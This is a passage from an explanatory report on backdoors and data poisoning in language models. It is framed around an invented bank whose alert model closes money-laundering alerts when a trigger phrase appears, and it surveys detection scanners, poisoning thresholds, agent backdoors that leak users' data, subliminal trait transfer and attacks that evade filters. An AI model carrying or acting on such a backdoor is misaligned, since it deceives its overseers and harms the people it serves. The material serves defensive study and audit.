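|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate, outlier and phrase filters | The examples | Yes, for fine-tuning data | Yes, for data the bank supplies |
| Spectral signatures | The examples and a model's representations of them | Yes, for fine-tuning data | Only by training an open model on the same data as a stand-in |
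| Training-data attribution | The examples, checkpoints and gradients | Yes, for fine-tuning data | No |
| Trigger reconstruction | Usually the weights | Yes | No, though the bank can test a list of guesses |
| Weight analysis | The weights and models for comparison | Yes, if it can find or train the comparison models | No |
| Activation probes | Activations and contrasting examples | Yes | No |

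Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the company's own scanner does not work on models available only through an API. A bank that uses a hosted model can ask the developer to run the scan, but must then rely on the developer's statement. Even a bank with its own copy of the model rarely has the base model's training data, so it can check only the data it added for backdoors.

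### What TrojAI found

TrojAI, which started in 2020, is the largest test of these methods. NIST and its partners built 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with backdoors, and research teams competed to identify which models had them. The models ranged from tiny networks to language models with 9 billion parameters. In each round, the teams received some labelled models to practise on, then submitted their detectors as sealed software packages. NIST ran these on models the teams had never seen, using machines cut off from the internet. The detectors estimated the probability that each model had a backdoor.

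The main score was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful method. The best reconstruction scores that Reese and colleagues list are 0.95 for models that judge a text's sentiment and 0.92 for models that answer questions, but the best in a round on models that classify network traffic is 0.71. Skill mattered as well as method. In one image round, one team scored 0.93 and another 0.61.

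Several backdoor detectors scored a perfect 1.00 in a 2024 round on language models, but the test set contained only 12 models. The organizers also included a backdoored model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time, and the triggers and responses were fixed strings. When the evaluators tried the four leading detectors on models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely and at worst were about as good as guessing. Weaker backdoors had made much less difference in an earlier round on question answering, where the median drop in AUC was under 0.05.

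The language-model result is bad news for the bank because a launderer doesn't need a reliable backdoor. If the phrase worked 60% of the time, it would still get about 30 of 50 suspicious alerts closed. An attacker who trained the backdoor a little less thoroughly might get fewer alerts closed but escape detection.

Weight analysis worked less well as models grew, because the traces of a backdoor became too faint to stand out among so many weights. Detectors also tended to fit the round they were built for. Many still worked when the architecture changed but were very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. Fine-tuning on short alerts takes fairly little compute, so a bank could work around this by training a few dozen alert models of its own and poisoning half of them. It could then use these models to calibrate a detector for its exact settings, though only for the kinds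 of backdoor it had thought of.

Probes did better on language models. The evaluators trained probes on 40 models, and the best probe for each backdoor averaged an AUC of 0.935. The average was 0.998 when the attacker's text had always come straight after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. However, the evaluators used the triggers to train the probes, and a bank that already knew the trigger would hardly need a probe.

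Some evidence suggests that probes can work without it. In research at Anthropic that followed *Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues built a probe from generic questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, paired with yes and no answers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes of this kind detected an imminent switch to bad behaviour with an AUC above 0.99. It also warns that the result may not hold for other model families or for backdoors trained to evade a known probe. Detection might be even harder in a model that sorts alerts, since it closes alerts routinely.

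Other researchers have tried to find the part of a model that holds the backdoor. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. TrojAI's researchers used one to look for a feature tied to the trigger word "playfully" but could not show that they had found it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports better results in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, where such features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the backdoor behaviour, so switching them off might not stop it.

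Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models remain an unsolved security problem. There are too many possible inputs to search, and an attacker can use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger. Their detectors were useful in many of the rounds, and they recommend testing models before deployment as one defence among several.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, published Microsoft's method for reconstructing triggers in language models. It avoids searching trillions of strings by getting the model to reveal its own training data. Language models memorize some of what they learn from, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. The scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. It works in four steps:

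1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. Much of the output resembles training data.
2. It groups the outputs and extracts strings that keep recurring.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and measures three things: whether the model processes the piece almost separately from the question, whether its output becomes less varied, and how far the output departs from the normal answer. The ten best candidates go forward.
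4. It checks whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour by more than a set amount.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of the backdoored models, the trigger produced a fixed sentence, and the scanner found a working trigger in 36 of them, or 88%. The other six backdoored models wrote insecure code when triggered, which is harder to detect because the code differs each time. The scanner detected five of these. It raised no false alarms on the clean models. It also had a higher detection rate than two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on the model families where the researchers compared them. For Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it detected 83% of the backdoors, compared with 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan.

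Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. If the true rate were 20%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms. That uncertainty matters a great deal to a bank with many models.

The study also found that triggers are "fuzzy". In the smallest model family, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger set off the backdoor, and that their position in the prompt made little difference. An inspector may therefore not need the full phrase "spring orchard renewal", because "orchard" alone might close enough alerts to raise suspicion. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, and that their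 method focuses on fixed phrases.

The scanner would need changes before the invented bank could rely on it. Its tests look for output that becomes unusually uniform, but the alert model always outputs one of two words. The strings that recur in the model's leaked training data would mostly be the standard wording of alerts. The researchers say that users can design other measures for the final step, and the bank could count how many plainly suspicious alerts the model closes when each candidate trigger is added. Nobody has shown how well this would work on a model like the bank's.

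### Later scanners

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the bank's case. It releases about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some sort messages into "safe" and "unsafe", and the token "pls" makes them call a harmful message safe. The inspector has the weights and knows what behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison.

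The crudest method worked best. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger to the list, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used gradients to search for the trigger never found it. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that break a model's safeguards whether or not it has a backdoor.

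These figures overstate how well the method would work in practice, because a real inspector would not already have the trigger on the list of candidates. A bank could test every token in a model's vocabulary, but this would find a three-word trigger only if one of the words was enough to activate it. Ranking first can also be weak evidence that a candidate is a trigger. In one of the safe-or-unsafe classifiers, 97% of the random tokens changed the label, so almost anything looked like a trigger. Hughes and colleagues reasonably treat this as a warning sign in itself, since a bank shouldn't deploy an alert model that closes suspicious alerts when someone adds a random word. They also found that a mathematical measure of how a candidate interacts with the weights removed most of the false triggers and kept nearly all the real ones.

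For triggers that are topics rather than strings, there is a more promising approach. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a public model they assume is clean and train it to copy the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour without its hidden behaviour. For any new prompt x, the inspector then adds up the gap between the two models over all layers l:

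s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(copy, x) − hₗ(suspect, x)‖

A large gap means the suspect model does something the copy never learned. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger also score high, so an inspector who has never seen the trigger can get a hint of what it is. For example, one test backdoor was triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and prompts about the books could point to this trigger.

The researchers scored 518 groups of prompts and measured how well the scores ranked groups related to the backdoor in the top ten. On this measure, a perfect ranking gets 1 and a random order gets about 0.02 or less. The version of the score described above achieved between 0.30 and 0.80 for eight backdoors. This is far better than chance, but the method only ranks prompts and doesn't determine whether a model has a backdoor. Some prompts will rank at the top even in a clean model, so a person has to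 decide whether they mean anything. The researchers also tested the premise of Microsoft's scanner on one of their own backdoored models and found only weak evidence that the model had memorized its poisoned data.

It is still unclear whether attackers can train backdoored models to evade these methods. Haselhorst and colleagues tried an attack that made the suspect model's activations more like the clean model's, but it could not hide the backdoor without weakening it. Hughes and colleagues tried a similar attack that kept a backdoored model close to the original on every ordinary input. This mostly ruined backdoors meant to switch off a model's refusals, but many of those meant to change its tone survived. Both groups tested attacks they had designed themselves, and a determined attacker would have more time.

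Once a backdoor is found, it still has to be removed. TrojAI scored removal by multiplying the share of the attack eliminated by the share of normal performance kept. One method for image classifiers scored above 0.9, while the leading entry on a language-model leaderboard in the final report scored 0.52. *Backdoor Collapse* describes a newer method that plants known backdoors in a compromised model so that the unknown one clusters with them inside the model, then trains the model to remove them all. It reduced the average attack success rate to 4.41% without knowledge of the trigger. If the backdoor came from the vendor's data, the invented bank has the simpler option of dropping that data and fine-tuning again. If it came from the base model, the bank can choose another one.

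### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

Better scanners may not be enough. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that in some cases a malicious trainer can build a backdoor that no efficient method will detect. A method is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The proof covers two situations, which need different assumptions.

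In the first case, the inspector can only send inputs to the model and see its answers, as when a bank uses a hosted model. The trainer takes an ordinary model and adds a component that checks for a digital signature hidden in the input. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it gives the original model's answer. A launderer with the private key could compute a valid payment reference for each alert, and it would look like a random code. Without the key, nobody can produce such a reference, so nobody can find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Seeing one reference used would not help, because it would not work on another alert. This result assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which almost all cryptographers accept but nobody has proved.

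Someone with the model's weights might notice the signature-checking component. The second situation addresses this, but only for simple networks. One such network multiplies the input x by random numbers gᵢ, adds a random shift bᵢ, and computes cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) for each i. Training sets only the weight of each value in the final score, and the sign of that score determines the answer.

The attacker chooses a secret direction s and draws the numbers gᵢ so that gᵢ · s is always very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to the input then shifts every cosine by half a turn. Since cos(a + π) = −cos(a), every term changes sign, and so does the score. In the alert example, "escalate" becomes "close". Anyone who knows s can check for the pattern in seconds. Nobody else can tell the numbers from ordinary random ones, even with the complete network and all its training data, provided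 that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. That problem is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The result for another simple network relies on a different assumption, that it is hard to find a hidden sparse pattern in noisy data.

Faster algorithms for lattice problems would not necessarily affect this proof. Some encryption systems use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes the systems more efficient. The backdoor proof relies on general lattices without that structure, so an algorithm that exploited the structure would not affect it. A fast algorithm for general lattices could undermine the cosine construction, but not the one that uses signatures, because signatures can be built without lattices.

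The proof shows that a skilled trainer can build certain undetectable backdoors, not that every backdoor is undetectable. Those backdoors are very different from the one in the bank's model. The malicious annotator controls only the text and labels of 250 examples, so they can't add a signature checker or choose the random numbers used in training, and must rely on the model learning to associate a phrase with a label. That kind of learning produces the fuzzy triggers and leaked examples that Microsoft's scanner exploits. Also, the proof for inspectors with full access covers networks whose first layer stays random, whereas training adjusts every layer of a language model.

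Of the five routes, the proof matters most for the base model, because its publisher controls the code, the random numbers and the weights. Choi and colleagues propose a rule that derives the random seed from the data. A rule like this would remove much of the freedom the cosine construction needs, but only if the publisher let someone check the training. Reese and colleagues mention evidence from Goldwasser and co-authors that neutralizing a backdoor may be practical even where detecting it is not. For now, a bank that downloads a base model cannot rule out this kind of backdoor by scanning, however good the scanner, so it has to decide whether it trusts the publisher.

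## How little poisoned data is enough and whether reviewers can see it

Backdoor scanners still struggle with large language models, but a bank would need them less if its staff could spot poisoned examples by reading the data. The first point on which the three views make different predictions is how many poisoned examples an attack takes and how likely a reviewer is to recognize one. The data checks that banks already do may be enough if an attacker has to alter thousands of examples or make changes that look odd. But if a few hundred normal-looking examples will do, a bank could follow the rules, hold a valid signature for every file and still train a backdoor into its model.

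### Counting poisoned documents

Earlier researchers usually described poisoning as a share of the training data. This made larger models seem harder to poison, because an attacker who needed 0.1% of the data would have to plant much more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, an October 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text, as developers normally do. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in each model's training text.

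Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. If the attack worked, the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up about one part in 620,000 of the training text.

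A second set of experiments used a different hidden behaviour, switching from English to German, in an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

These behaviours are weak. A model that suddenly writes gibberish is a nuisance but would not help a money launderer much. The researchers chose the behaviour partly because they could measure it during training. Their poisoned documents would look strange to anyone who opened one, and would go unnoticed only because nobody reads 260 billion tokens of training text. The study is therefore good evidence about how few documents an attacker needs, but provides little evidence about whether a reviewer could recognize them.

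The pretraining results matter to the invented bank mainly because of its base model, but the study's separate fine-tuning experiments are more relevant to the vendor's 40,000 alerts. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Each dataset contained ordinary instructions, harmful requests with refusals, and the same number of harmful requests followed by the trigger and a harmful answer. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made very little difference. The same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. The poisoned Llama models still behaved normally when the trigger was absent or when a similar phrase replaced it.

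The bank's dataset of 100,000 examples is about as large as the largest of these, so mixing the vendor's alerts with 60,000 clean ones may not dilute the poison much. But the figure of 250 comes from pretraining, where the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, roughly ten times as many as in a 120-word alert. Souly and colleagues also note that they tested a narrow range of behaviours and that more complex ones might need more data.

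### Three ways to poison an agent

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert and colleagues planted a more damaging behaviour in AI agents that use software tools or browse the web. When the trigger appeared, the agent sent a user's confidential information to an outside server and then, in many cases, finished its task. The researchers tested attacks through the fine-tuning data, the base model, and the environment where the data is recorded.

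In the first, the attacker supplies some of the training examples. The table shows how many examples the attack needed for a shop's customer-service agent and for a web-browsing agent.

| Agent | Clean examples | Poisoned examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | About 4,000 | 40 | 0% |
| Customer service | About 4,000 | 80 | 1% |
| Customer service | About 4,000 | 100 | 97% |
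| Web browsing | About 45,000 | 225 | Above 0%, the fewest with any effect |
| Web browsing | About 45,000 | 454 | 99% |

The customer-service backdoor first appeared at 80 examples, but it barely worked until the researchers added 20 more. Neither a fixed number nor a fixed share explains both rows of results, since 100 examples are 2.5% of the smaller dataset and 225 are 0.5% of the larger one. The two tasks differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much the share matters. If the share does matter, the 250 alerts in the bank's data might be too few, since they make up only 0.25% of it.

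The second point of compromise is the base model. The researchers took agents that already had a backdoor and fine-tuned them on clean data, using as many as 5,000 examples for the customer-service agent. Its attack success rate stayed above 90%, and the web agent's stayed at 100%. In a separate test, three rounds of reinforcement learning that rewarded a backdoored customer-service agent for completing tasks only lowered the rate from 99.7% to 99.6%. The agent could leak the data and still complete the task, so the reward didn't discourage the leak. Only 5% of that agent's original training examples carried the backdoor. The the share was much higher for the agents fine-tuned on clean data, at half for the customer-service agent and a quarter for the web agent, so clean fine-tuning might work better against a backdoor planted with fewer poisoned examples.

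In the third case, the attacker plants instructions in a web page or a tool's output without touching the dataset. A stronger agent reads them while a developer records it to produce training data for smaller agents. About 5% of the customer-service recordings and 2.3% of the web recordings were poisoned. After fine-tuning, the smaller agents obeyed the planted instructions 100% of the time in customer service, up from 17%, and 92% of the time on the web, up from 41%. The bank could face a similar attack if its vendor used a language model to label alerts built from real payments, because customers write the payment references that the model would read.

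### Why safety filters missed the examples

Boisvert and colleagues also ran the poisoned datasets through four safety models, which developers use to flag harmful content. Where an attacker had supplied examples directly, the most sensitive model flagged 7.8% of the poisoned customer-service examples and 51.8% of the clean ones. It was reacting to the addresses and credit card numbers that customers give a shop. On the web data, it flagged clean examples slightly more often than poisoned ones.

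One filter, AprielGuard, did much better against the poisoned environment. It caught 69% of the poisoned web recordings and raised no false alarms, presumably because these recordings contained the planted instructions themselves. But it missed more than 370 of the 1,242, and the researchers had already found that 225 could have an effect. On the customer-service data, the best filter missed 158 of 200, when 100 were enough. Removing most of the poisoned data may therefore achieve very little if the attacker supplied a lot of it.

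The filters examined each step separately, but sending data to a server can be a legitimate part of an agent's work. A reviewer has to know what the user asked for to see that the agent shouldn't have sent the data. Checking the bank's labels also requires context. "Close" is the right label for most alerts, and only someone who reads the café owner's deposits can tell that it is wrong for that alert. A bank's investigators are better qualified to make this judgement than a general safety filter, but they can't read everything.

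### What a sample of alerts can catch

Suppose the fine-tuning data has N examples, of which k are poisoned. Staff read n examples chosen at random, and they recognize a poisoned example with probability r when they see one. The chance that any one reading exposes the attack is the chance of drawing a poisoned example, k/N, times the chance of recognizing it, r. All n readings miss with probability (1 − rk/N)ⁿ, so the chance of detecting at least one poisoned example is about

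1 − (1 − rk/N)ⁿ

For the bank, N = 100,000 and k = 250. If staff read 500 alerts and always recognize a poisoned one, the chance is 71%. If they recognize only one in ten, it drops to 12%. The value of k is assumed, since none of the experiments above measured how many poisoned alerts it takes to backdoor a model like the bank's. Other values give quite different results:

| Poisoned examples (k) | Chance of detection if r = 1 | Chance of detection if r = 0.1 |
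|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 5% |
| 250 | 71% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 39% |

The bank can improve its chances without reading more alerts. All 250 poisoned examples are in the vendor's 40,000, so if staff take their 500 alerts from that file alone, the chance rises to 96% for r = 1 and 27% for r = 0.1. Reading them takes 25 hours at three minutes per alert. But sampling only the vendor's file would miss any examples an insider adds to the in-house data, so a careful bank would sample both.

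A reviewer who recognizes a poisoned example in this sense realizes that something is wrong with it, but may not realize that someone did it on purpose. If 2% of the vendor's labels are honest mistakes, a sample of 500 from its file will contain about ten such mistakes and three poisoned alerts. A reviewer who found a single "spring orchard renewal" alert would probably record it as another annotator's error. One who found two might notice the shared phrase. Even reviewers who spot every wrong label have a 36% chance of finding at least two poisoned alerts in a sample of 500 from all 100,000 examples, and an 82% chance if they sample only the vendor's. Staff should therefore take anything unusual in each wrongly closed alert and search the whole file for it, which takes seconds and would turn up the other 249.

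The value of r depends on the attack and on how staff do the review. The spring orchard alerts describe clearly suspicious conduct, so an experienced investigator who labels them without seeing the vendor's answer should disagree with nearly all of the vendor's labels. Someone who only skims the file to check that the fields are filled in might disagree with none. An attacker could also lower r by choosing borderline alerts, for which "close" is a defensible answer, but the model might then need more of them to learn the trigger. Because r and k enter the formula only as a product, the reviewers' chances stay the same if halving r forces the attacker to double k.

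### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

For some attacks, r may be close to zero. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a trait through data that has no visible connection with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often says "cat". A reviewer could read every list and find nothing wrong, because the lists contain only numbers.

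The effect can pass between unrelated models, but it is usually far weaker than when the teacher and student are the same model. Cloud and colleagues had concluded that the two must share a base model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned small models on number lists from many different teachers. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any student in the comparison group. Among these, the median rise in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points. When the two models had started from different random weights and been trained on text in a different order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 percentage points.

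The bank and its vendor could quite plausibly use the same base model, because many firms build on the same few open-weight families. The vendor could easily generate synthetic alerts with the model that the bank later fine-tunes.

Researchers disagree about how much the training method matters. Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect is fragile. It appeared when they trained the student with low-rank adapters, small add-on sets of weights that a firm trains while leaving the base model unchanged, but disappeared when they adjusted all the student's weights. It also usually faded when the standing instructions at the start of a conversation differed between training and testing.

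Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) corrected part of this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They tuned the size of the training steps separately for each setting and found that the smallest adapters passed on the trait most strongly. After training on about 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats, a student with the smallest adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all adjustable. Adding more lists strengthened the effect, and with enough of them it also appeared without adapters. This is a concern for banks because adapters are a cheap and popular way to fine-tune, and Naik and colleagues' design uses one for each task. A bank also normally uses the same standing instructions in training and in service, so the fragility that Nief and colleagues observed would not protect it.

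Still, most of these experiments concern general preferences, such as a fondness for cats, which are very different from a rule to close alerts that contain a certain phrase. The number lists also don't resemble a bank's data.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) came closer to a practical attack. Their teacher model answered ordinary requests concisely while secretly favouring a subject such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, and they removed every answer that referred to the subject. Student models from other families still picked up the preference. The researchers tried 11 defences on the data, including a language model told exactly what to look for and another that rewrote every answer. None worked consistently. In the main detection tests, no defence flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, and the defences flagged clean data at similar rates. The sampling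 formula doesn't help here, because reading more examples reveals poisoning only if reviewers flag poisoned examples more often than clean ones.

The researchers also made a version with a trigger, in which students favoured Catholicism more strongly when a question mentioned Ronald Reagan. Half of the 50,000 training examples were poisoned. Unlike the attacks in the 2025 study, Phantom Transfer depended on the share of poisoned data: 2,000 poisoned examples in 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in 10,000. An annotator who controlled 250 of the bank's 100,000 examples would therefore probably fail with this method. A vendor that generated its whole batch with a compromised model would be a more serious threat, because it would control 40% of the data.

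Draganov and colleagues did not formally test whether people could spot the poison. Feng and colleagues report that later investigation found that people and language models can often identify traces of the preference by reading the data. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, had some success by examining a whole dataset at once. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted the numbers for a clean model's answer to the same request, and averaged the differences. Then they looked for the 20 terms in a large vocabulary that were nearest to that average.

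With a clean copy of the model that produced the data, a term related to the hidden subject appeared among the 20 in 97% of cases, and a term related to some other candidate subject appeared in 7%. When the source model was unknown, the figures were 57% and 11%. A preference too faint to see in one answer may thus become visible in the average of thousands. But every dataset tested was fully poisoned, and the signal would be much fainter if only a small share of the examples carried it.

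Shah, Chooi and colleagues found in *Covert Influence Between Language Models* that people had more trouble detecting hidden signals in number lists than in ordinary text, but the lists were less effective at passing traits between different models. An attacker who doesn't know which base model the bank uses would therefore probably have to rely on text, where reviewers have a better chance of detecting the signal.

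### Attacks split across components

An attacker might also split an attack into parts that each look harmless alone. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested this on two files that accompany a finished model, without changing the training data or weights. One was a wrapper, the program that prepares the model's input and formats its output, and the other was a settings file. The wrapper altered the model's answer only if a hidden mark in the wrapper and values in the settings file passed a joint check.

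On the five models in the main test, the altered output appeared in 91% to 100% of cases without defences. Inspecting the settings file reduced this to between 73% and 80%, and scanning the wrapper reduced it to between 71% and 78%. Signing the model but not the two text files reduced it to between 75% and 82%. Signing the complete bundle, including the wrapper and settings, blocks the attack if the signer starts from clean files, but a dishonest publisher could sign altered ones.

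These results don't show that poisoned training data can be split this way, such as between two vendors whose files are harmless until the bank mixes them. The alterations did no damage and were mostly an added banner or disclaimer. The joint check also needed a secret key in the running system's settings, so an attacker who only published the files would need someone to add the key there.

The bank should still guard against changes to the wrapper. A few lines of altered code could change "escalate" to "close" after the model had answered correctly. Reviewers could read all 100,000 examples, and a scanner could inspect every weight, without finding the change. The cheapest protection is to list the wrapper and its settings in the AI bill of materials, with a hash for each, and to have a second person review any change to them.

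### From the laboratory to a bank

None of these experiments used a bank's data. The closest published case is probably Karlsen and Eilertsen's attack on classifiers of computer-security alerts, which also aimed to make the model dismiss something it should have reported. Results from chatbots and shopping agents can suggest what might happen to the invented bank's model, but its numbers could be much higher or lower.

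A real attacker faces some harder conditions than researchers do. Researchers choose the model and the training settings and can try again when an attack fails, but an annotator at a contractor usually gets one attempt and may not know which bank will buy the data. That attempt may fail because success can depend sharply on the number of poisoned examples. In Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service task, 40 examples had no effect and 100 worked almost every time. Model size also made a difference, with 200 poisoned examples giving an attack success rate of 47% in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100% in one with 7 billion. The choice of trigger mattered even more. For the web agent, with 5% of the data poisoned, a natural-language trigger worked 98% of the time and a random-looking string of the same length only 8%. Souly and colleagues add that there is less research on how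 feasible it is to infiltrate fine-tuning data in practice than on how feasible it is to poison public web text.

Other conditions favour the attacker. The alert model only has to learn when to output one word instead of another, which may take fewer examples than teaching an agent to use a tool. The trigger phrase, "spring orchard renewal", consists of ordinary words. A launderer could also profit from a backdoor that worked only half the time. An attacker who doesn't know how many poisoned examples are needed can add extra ones. An annotator who labels 2,300 alerts could poison 1,000 as easily as 250.

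But a margin makes the attack easier to find. With 1,000 poisoned alerts in the vendor's file, a reviewer who relabelled 100 at random would have a 92% chance of drawing at least one. This supports the view that existing practice can cover the risk of crude mislabelling, provided that the bank already has experienced investigators relabel a sample without seeing the vendor's labels. In SR 26-2, regulators expect banks to assess their choice of data but don't ask for this blind relabelling. The evidence on subtler attacks supports inspecting the model or the dataset as a whole, though the subtlest attacks have so far needed either a closely related base model or a large share of the data.

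The bank could estimate its own value of r by secretly mixing 50 harmless test copies of poisoned alerts into the sample its reviewers read, counting how many they catch, and removing all 50 before training. If the reviewers caught five, r would be about 0.1, and they would have to read roughly 4,800 of the vendor's alerts, which would take about 240 hours, for a 95% chance of catching at least one of 250 poisoned ones. The estimate would apply only to the kind of poisoning the bank had thought to plant.

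## Whether a clean test result can be trusted

If a bank's reviewers miss the poisoned alerts, the bank can still test the finished model. Supervisors rely heavily on testing, but the three views differ on how much it proves. Someone who trusts the existing risk rules would take 95% accuracy on 10,000 unseen cases as solid evidence that the model works. Someone who wants signed data would ask who could have edited those cases. Someone who wants to inspect the model would say that a test covers only the inputs it contains.

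### Why accuracy misses a backdoor

Suppose each of the invented bank's 10,000 test cases has a one-in-a-million chance of containing the trigger phrase by accident. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

The bank would need about 3 million test cases to raise this chance to 95%. The one-in-a-million figure is assumed, but the attacker can always choose a rarer phrase.

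Even a much more common trigger would barely affect the score. If the phrase appeared in one alert in 1,000, about ten test cases would contain it. Roughly 80% of the bank's alerts should be closed anyway, so the backdoor would change the answer in only two of the ten, and accuracy would fall from 95% to 94.98%. Random variation in which 10,000 alerts the bank picked moves the score by about 0.2 percentage points either way. The Federal Reserve mentions testing on cases from a later period, but this would help only if the launderer had started using the phrase by then.

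In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned 10% of the training data for a small model that labels requests to a chatbot as safe or unsafe, a task much like sorting alerts. The attack success rate rose from 45% to 83%. Accuracy on ordinary requests barely changed, from 92.72% to 92.74%, so a test of accuracy alone would not have revealed the poisoning.

### Poisoned medical models

The best-known demonstration comes from medicine, another regulated field, where Alber and co-authors published a simulated attack in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They used the Pile, a public collection of text used to train language models. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and replaced some of the genuine text with convincing misinformation written by GPT-3.5. They then reduced the amount of misinformation in steps to see how little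 was enough for the attack to work.

Reviewers still found more harmful answers when 0.001% of the training text, or one part in 100,000, was poisoned. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, report that harmful answers to adversarial prompts increased by 4.8%. TechSpot, using a different measure, reports that over 7% of all answers contained incorrect information. Yet the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks. The researchers estimated that a similar attack on a 70-billion-parameter model would take 40,000 fake articles, which would cost less than $100 to generate.

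Checking each answer did catch the errors. A program picked out the medical terms in the model's output and compared the claims with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. NYU Langone, where the researchers work, reports that this caught 91.9% of the malicious content in a simulation. Artsi and colleagues put its precision at 81.3%, so nearly one flag in five was a false alarm.

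The check works even if the bank doesn't know how someone poisoned the model, because the facts in the graph do not come from the model's training data. The bank's old monitoring rules can provide a similar check. A rule could hold any "close" decision on an account with ten or more cash deposits just under the reporting threshold in a week, which would have stopped the café owner's alert from disappearing. But such rules cover only schemes that somebody has written down, and the bank bought a model partly to deal with the others.

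Fine-tuning data can do similar damage. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on patient notes paired with either normal or harmful answers. The version trained on normal answers recommended vaccination for 99.5% of patients, compared with 20.4% for the version trained on harmful answers. In another task, recommendations of dangerous drug combinations rose from 0.5% to 60.2%.

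Yang and colleagues describe the effect on three standard medical benchmarks as negligible, which slightly understates it. The poisoned models scored between 2.7 percentage points higher and 6.5 points lower than their clean counterparts, and the largest drops are probably too big to be chance. But a hospital with only the poisoned model would have had no clean one to compare it with, and a score of 61% on a hard exam does not suggest sabotage.

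In both studies, a tester who asked enough questions about vaccines or the other affected subjects would have found the harm, because no secret phrase hid it. The spring orchard backdoor is harder to find because a tester could ask about every kind of laundering and never type the phrase. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a 2026 review, concludes from the *Nature Medicine* study that benchmark performance alone cannot be a primary safety signal.

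### Leaked answers

The only flaw in the tests described so far was that they lacked the right cases. A test can also mislead if the model finds the answers during the test or saw them in training, if someone altered the answer key, or if an automated judge scores answers incorrectly.

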